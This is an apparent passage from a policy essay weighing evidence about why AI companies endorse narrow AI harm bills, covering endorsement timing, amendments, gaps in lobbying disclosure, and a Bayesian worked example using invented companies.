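AI policy experts also disagree about these motives. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report 17 interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other experts, who gave several explanations for why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. One said that some companies put public health and safety first. Another agreed that some were sincere but thought more self-interested companies could co-opt their positions. A third said that large companies may back a rule for political advantage while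 their competitors are doing something unpopular. A former congressional staffer suspected that they want to turn their existing practices into law, which would require little of them and force competitors to catch up.

None of these answers quite describes a strategic concession, but three interviewees said companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose systems. That distinction is close to the split between narrow harm bills and frontier bills.

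Better evidence comes from behaviour that one motive makes much more likely than another.

### When the company spoke

A company has reason to endorse a bill while its passage is in doubt if it sincerely wants the law or hopes legislators will pass it instead of a frontier law. A company that mainly wants to improve its reputation can wait until the bill is almost certain to pass. X endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act only after the Senate had passed it twice, which best fits reputational positioning.

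Early support counts against the reputational explanation but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The status of frontier bills at the time can help with that. Support that fades once a frontier bill fails suggests a concession. Support that merely coincides with a frontier vote is weaker evidence, because the end of a session brings many votes at once, as it did for AB 3211 and SB 1047. A sincere company may also wait for the final text before committing.

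The recorded date of an endorsement may also be wrong. A company that wrote to a committee in April may seem to have first supported a bill in August, when it issued a press release. Lobbyists' letters to the California legislature are public records, but staff release them only on request and usually one bill at a time, CalMatters (2026) explained in March. Legislators consider more than 2,000 bills a year, and each can attract dozens of letters. CalMatters asked for all the letters the Assembly received between 1 January and 10 February and had to wait until May, when many of the bills had already changed or died. Two bills to put the letters online never got a hearing in the Assembly, although at least ten other state legislatures publish theirs, CalMatters (2026) reported that month.

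Changes of position can also be missing from the record. Lobbyists' pages in CalMatters' database, such as *Capitol Advocacy*, show the last recorded position on each bill, so an association that opposed a chatbot bill in spring and backed it in September could look as if it had supported the bill all along.

### What happened to the cost of the bill

If a company changes its position on a bill after an amendment, the content of the amendment can help identify the company's motive. Some amendments remove duties that nobody could carry out, such as watermarking text before any program could do it. These amendments make a bill both better and cheaper to comply with, so new support is weak evidence of motive. An amendment that removes an effective but expensive protection is more useful evidence, because it should attract strategic supporters and put off sincere ones. A company concerned only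 with its image would probably not respond to either kind of amendment unless the amendment made the news.

Outsiders often can't judge whether a protection was effective, but they can see how the groups most concerned about the harm reacted. Children's groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after it lost its requirement for outside audits, just as the CCIA and the Chamber of Progress moved towards supporting it. These reactions are evidence of strategic concession, though they don't prove it.

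Support for a bill is harder to explain away if it continues after the cost rises. The three versions of Duo, the invented company from the earlier decision rule, each endorsed NO FAKES at an added expected cost of $300,000 a year. If amendments raised the bill's cost from $3 million to $5 million, the added expected cost would rise to $500,000.

- The strategic Duo expected to save $460,000 on frontier laws, so it withdraws.
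- The sincere Duo stays if the new duties also prevent more harm. If it values the harm prevented at $7 million instead of $5 million, a 10-point increase in the bill's chances is worth $700,000.
- The reputational Duo expected good publicity worth $400,000, so it withdraws too, unless doing so would bring bad publicity worth more than $100,000.

The last condition is a serious problem for this test. Few companies would want to explain why they stopped supporting a child-safety bill once it became stronger, so a company may keep supporting the bill to avoid embarrassment.

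Amendments can also add some burdens on companies while removing others. In the same summer, amendments to Adam's Law added rules on emotional reliance and removed punitive damages, so OpenAI's support for the final version is weaker evidence of its motives than it would be if every change had gone against the company.

### Whether money and lobbyists match the words

If a company endorsed a narrow bill as a strategic concession, it should spend far more on fighting frontier bills than on passing the narrow one. If its support is sincere, it should send lobbyists to argue for the narrow bill even in meetings that nobody will report, while a company concerned with its image would do better to buy advertisements. Low spending on the narrow bill reveals little about the company's motive if the bill was going to pass anyway.

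Anthropic passes a version of this test on frontier rules because it has paid a group that campaigns for them. Most companies' spending is much harder to compare with what they say because the official reports leave out the necessary details.

Federal lobbying reports follow the U.S. Code's *Reports by registered lobbyists*, and the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) explains California's lobbying reports. The table compares the two systems.

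| Information | Federal quarterly report | California quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Bills lobbied on | Bill numbers, as far as practicable | Bills "actively lobbied", by number or description |
| Side taken | Not required | Not required |
| Money | One total per client, or for a company's own lobbying | One total per client, or for a company's own lobbying |
| Sum spent on each bill | Not required | Not required |
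| Officials contacted | Chambers of Congress and agencies | Offices and staff not required |
| Who lobbied on what | Lobbyists listed by broad issue area | Links between lobbyists and bills not required |

The California manual includes a sample report from an invented lobbying firm. The report lists a $9,000 payment from one client and three Assembly bills, but it doesn't show how much of the money went toward each bill or whether the client supported or opposed them.

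The same gap affects much larger sums. Google spent more on lobbying in California in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined, according to CalMatters (2025). Most of the increase came in the third quarter, when Google was fighting a media bill and AI regulations, and it got the outcome it wanted on both. The reports don't divide the money between the two, so they can't show how much Google was willing to pay to stop AI rules.

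About $7 million of Google's money went through the CCIA. Google had to report paying it and the CCIA had to report spending it, so adding their reports together would count it twice.

Companies can also lobby on a bill without publicly supporting or opposing it. The utility PacifiCorp reported spending over $13.4 million to influence California officials in 2024, but took no public position on any bill. KQED found that AT&T lobbied on two bills about state internet contracts without taking a public position on either. If an AI company did the same with a frontier bill, its lobbying report would show that it was interested in the bill, but not what it wanted.

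Some lobbying never appears in the reports. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) compares the public stances of 836 firms with their lobbying and campaign donations. Of those firms, 185 (22%) had filed no federal lobbying report between 2008 and 2025. They may still have lobbied, because a company need not register if it spends less than $16,000 a quarter on its own lobbying or $3,500 on an outside firm. A similar study of AI companies would be valuable, but a company's total spending doesn't show whether its lobbyists argued for the position it took in public.

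Lobbying reports can also contain errors that nobody finds. California's Franchise Tax Board is supposed to audit them but has audited few firms since 2019, and the law doesn't penalise it for failing to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Skirts Mandated Checks on Lobbyists Spending Millions*.

Researchers who can't see what lobbyists asked for often count the lobbyists instead. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation. They found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on these issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure was 26% of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 such lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta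 55.

These figures are good evidence that companies have far more access to Congress than advocacy groups do, but poor evidence of motive. A lobbyist who spent the year on tax bills and mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked only on AI, and a lobbyist supporting a deepfake bill counts the same as one opposing audits. The search also misses people who lobbied on AI but described it in other words.

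Totals for individual companies have the same weakness. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's larger total could equally reflect its support for frontier rules or its dispute with the government over military uses of its models.

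Companies have other ways to win influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes donations to political parties, former policymakers who work for AI companies, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. None of these would show up as money spent on a particular bill.

### Whether private positions match public ones

A sincere company should ask for roughly the same thing in private meetings as in its public letter. A company offering a strategic concession might make its support depend on conditions such as preemption or the withdrawal of a frontier bill. A company acting for its reputation has less reason to follow up on its endorsement, or might quietly ask for weaker duties after getting the credit.

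Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private", citing two press reports rather than their own interviews. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a survey of developers' positions posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the same impression but by its own account relies entirely on public information. The claim may well be true, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing what a sample of AI companies asked for in private with what they said in public.

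Such a study would be difficult. Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence isn't public, yet they contacted no experts then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 13 of the 17 interviews, interviewees identified advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, as an important channel of influence. In 15, they identified agenda-setting, in which companies influence what policymakers consider a problem. A company that does this well may never need to ask for a weaker bill. The interviewees were not a random sample, so these counts don't show how common each practice is.

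Written comments to federal agencies are easier to study. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how such comments introduce evidence to regulators. But companies know that anyone can read their comments, so the comments can't reveal a company's private position.

A company's private and public positions can also differ for innocent reasons. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, may reflect a guess about what Congress would pass. The conditions attached to a private offer are therefore better evidence of motive than how strict a rule the company proposes. A company might ask for weaker audits because it doubts that audits work, but if it offers to support a deepfake bill on the condition that legislators drop an audit bill, it has linked the two bills itself.

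Trade associations complicate the comparison further, because a member may disagree with its association. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought larger companies have more control over what associations do, so it helps to know who pays. Google supplied about 95% of what the CCIA spent on lobbying in California in 2024. The CCIA's opposition to AB 3211 that August is therefore better evidence of Google's wishes than an association's position usually is of a member's, although Google may have intended the money mainly for the fight over the media bill. The opposition is hardly evidence of what the CCIA's other members wanted.

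### Whether companies with different costs took different sides

If companies endorse narrow harm bills mainly because compliance costs little, the companies with the lowest compliance costs should be the most willing to endorse them. If the endorsements are a strategic concession, the strongest supporters should also be the companies with the most to lose from frontier laws. Support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act fits neither prediction well. Meta, TikTok and Snap endorsed it although they would have to remove the images it covers, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have paid almost nothing to comply, apparently stayed silent.

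If companies sincerely agree with the bills they endorse, those with similar costs should sometimes disagree, because their leaders believe different things. If they are trying to improve their reputations, support should come mostly from famous companies under criticism. It could also come from a company whose competitor is in trouble, as an interviewee suggested to Wei and colleagues. OpenAI's support for the DEFIANCE Act after the Grok scandal would fit that pattern.

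A company's costs and beliefs are often related, which makes the results hard to interpret. Leaders who worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to have already paid for a safety programme, so they might support a frontier law because they sincerely agree with it or because it would give them an advantage over rivals.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One said that regulatory barriers don't matter much when training a model can cost billions of dollars. The other said developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they weren't trying to protect a market. The second argument was reasonable in early 2024 but is weak now.

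### Whether documents or insiders state the motive

The evidence so far is indirect, but internal emails could show motive directly. If the company backed the narrow bill as a strategic concession, somebody there probably discussed using it to stop a frontier bill. If its support was sincere, the emails should be about victims and whether the rules would work. If it was protecting its image, they should be about journalists, customers or a coming hearing.

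Even then, the email might show only what one person thought. A lobbyist trying to persuade a reluctant executive might argue that a deepfake bill would reduce pressure on the company, while another executive had already decided to support the bill because of the victims. Former employees can also know only part of what happened, and they may have a grievance against the company or own shares in it.

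In June 2026, the White House offered to trade child-safety and likeness bills for preemption. The offer is the clearest statement of an exchange so far, but it shows what politicians wanted to do, not why any company had endorsed those bills.

### Updating on two pieces of evidence

An invented example shows how to combine several pieces of evidence. Solo, the developer without a platform, endorses a chatbot bill a week before the final vote, just after legislators remove the audit requirement. A year later, the legislators propose a stronger law that restores the audits, and Solo supports that too.

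Assume that Solo has one main motive and that an observer starts by considering all three equally likely. The observer can use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each new fact. They multiply the probability of each motive by the chance that a company with that motive would have behaved as Solo did. Then they divide each product by the sum of the three products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

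| Motive | Starting probability | Chance of late support after the amendment | Probability after the first fact | Chance of supporting the stronger law | Probability after both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic concession | 33.3% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Sincere agreement | 33.3% | 20% | 16.7% | 60% | 40% |
| Reputational positioning | 33.3% | 40% | 33.3% | 30% | 40% |

Late support makes strategic concession the most likely explanation, at 50%. Support for the stronger law then lowers that probability to 20%, because a company that wanted a law that was cheap to comply with would probably have opposed an expensive one.

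The result depends heavily on the percentages in the two "chance" columns, which are guesses. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Strategic concession | Sincere agreement | Reputational positioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The audits were badly designed, so a sincere company had a 50% chance of waiting for the amendment | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
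| Solo already paid for audits, so the chances of supporting the stronger law were 40%, 60% and 50% | 43% | 21% | 36% |
| Withdrawing would have been embarrassing, so a company protecting its image had a 70% chance of supporting the stronger law | 13% | 26% | 61% |

Each motive becomes the most likely under one of the changed assumptions, and all three changes are plausible, so two people can agree on everything Solo did and still disagree about why. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. A cynic who started with 60% on strategic concession and 20% on each of the other motives would end at 43% for strategic concession under the original assumptions, instead of 20%.

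The disagreement should narrow if they find out more about Solo. Its accounts would show whether it already paid for audits, and an independent auditor could say whether the audits in the original bill were badly designed. An email describing the chatbot bill as a way to stop a frontier law could almost settle the question by itself. Suppose such an email had a 30% chance of becoming public if that was Solo's motive, and a 1% chance if it wasn't, perhaps because a lobbyist had misunderstood the company's reasons. Finding it would raise the probability of strategic concession from 20% to 88%. Not finding it would lower the probability only to 15%, because most such emails never become public.
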